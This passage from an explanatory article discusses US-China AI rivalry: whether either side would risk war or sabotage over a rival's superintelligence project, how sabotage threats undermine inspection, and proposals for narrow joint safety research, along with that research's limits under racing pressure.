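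Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their skepticism lowers the risk of a preventive war, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less believable. Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it became clear that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

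The threat of sabotage would also tend to make inspection harder. A country that fears sabotage will bury its data centers, scatter them or keep outsiders away, and a rival that can no longer see them will assume the worst. A treaty might reserve sabotage as a last-resort punishment for a country that inspectors had caught cheating. Without a treaty, each government would decide alone, on secret evidence, when the other had gone too far.

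### Making AI safer without slowing it

Some people conclude that neither country can be persuaded to slow down, but that both can be persuaded to make AI safer. The Chinese scholar in aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She recommends narrow projects on risks the two countries clearly share, such as comparing methods for evaluating model safety or rehearsing responses to an accident. Bessent's plans for the dialogue are much the same.

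Rendall and colleagues also think steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Governments could favor uses that help defenders more than attackers, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in software, though more research is needed on how far anyone can shift that balance. Rendall and colleagues think joint work on safety might succeed even if every other proposal failed. If both countries know how to control a superintelligence, it matters less which of them builds one first.

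A nationalist has to concede very little to accept this approach, because even a country that cares nothing for its rival is safer if the rival keeps control of its own AI. The two countries can start without a treaty, and neither has to give up its place in the race.

Joint safety research may not be enough, however, if safety takes time that a race doesn't allow. A method for controlling AI doesn't help if a laboratory skips it to save three months. Some cooperation could also speed up AI development, since a company that trusts its safety tests may feel free to move faster. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to increase secrecy and make joint safety research more difficult, because a laboratory that is trying to win has reason to hide what its models can do, including the dangerous capabilities that the other side's researchers would most need to know about.
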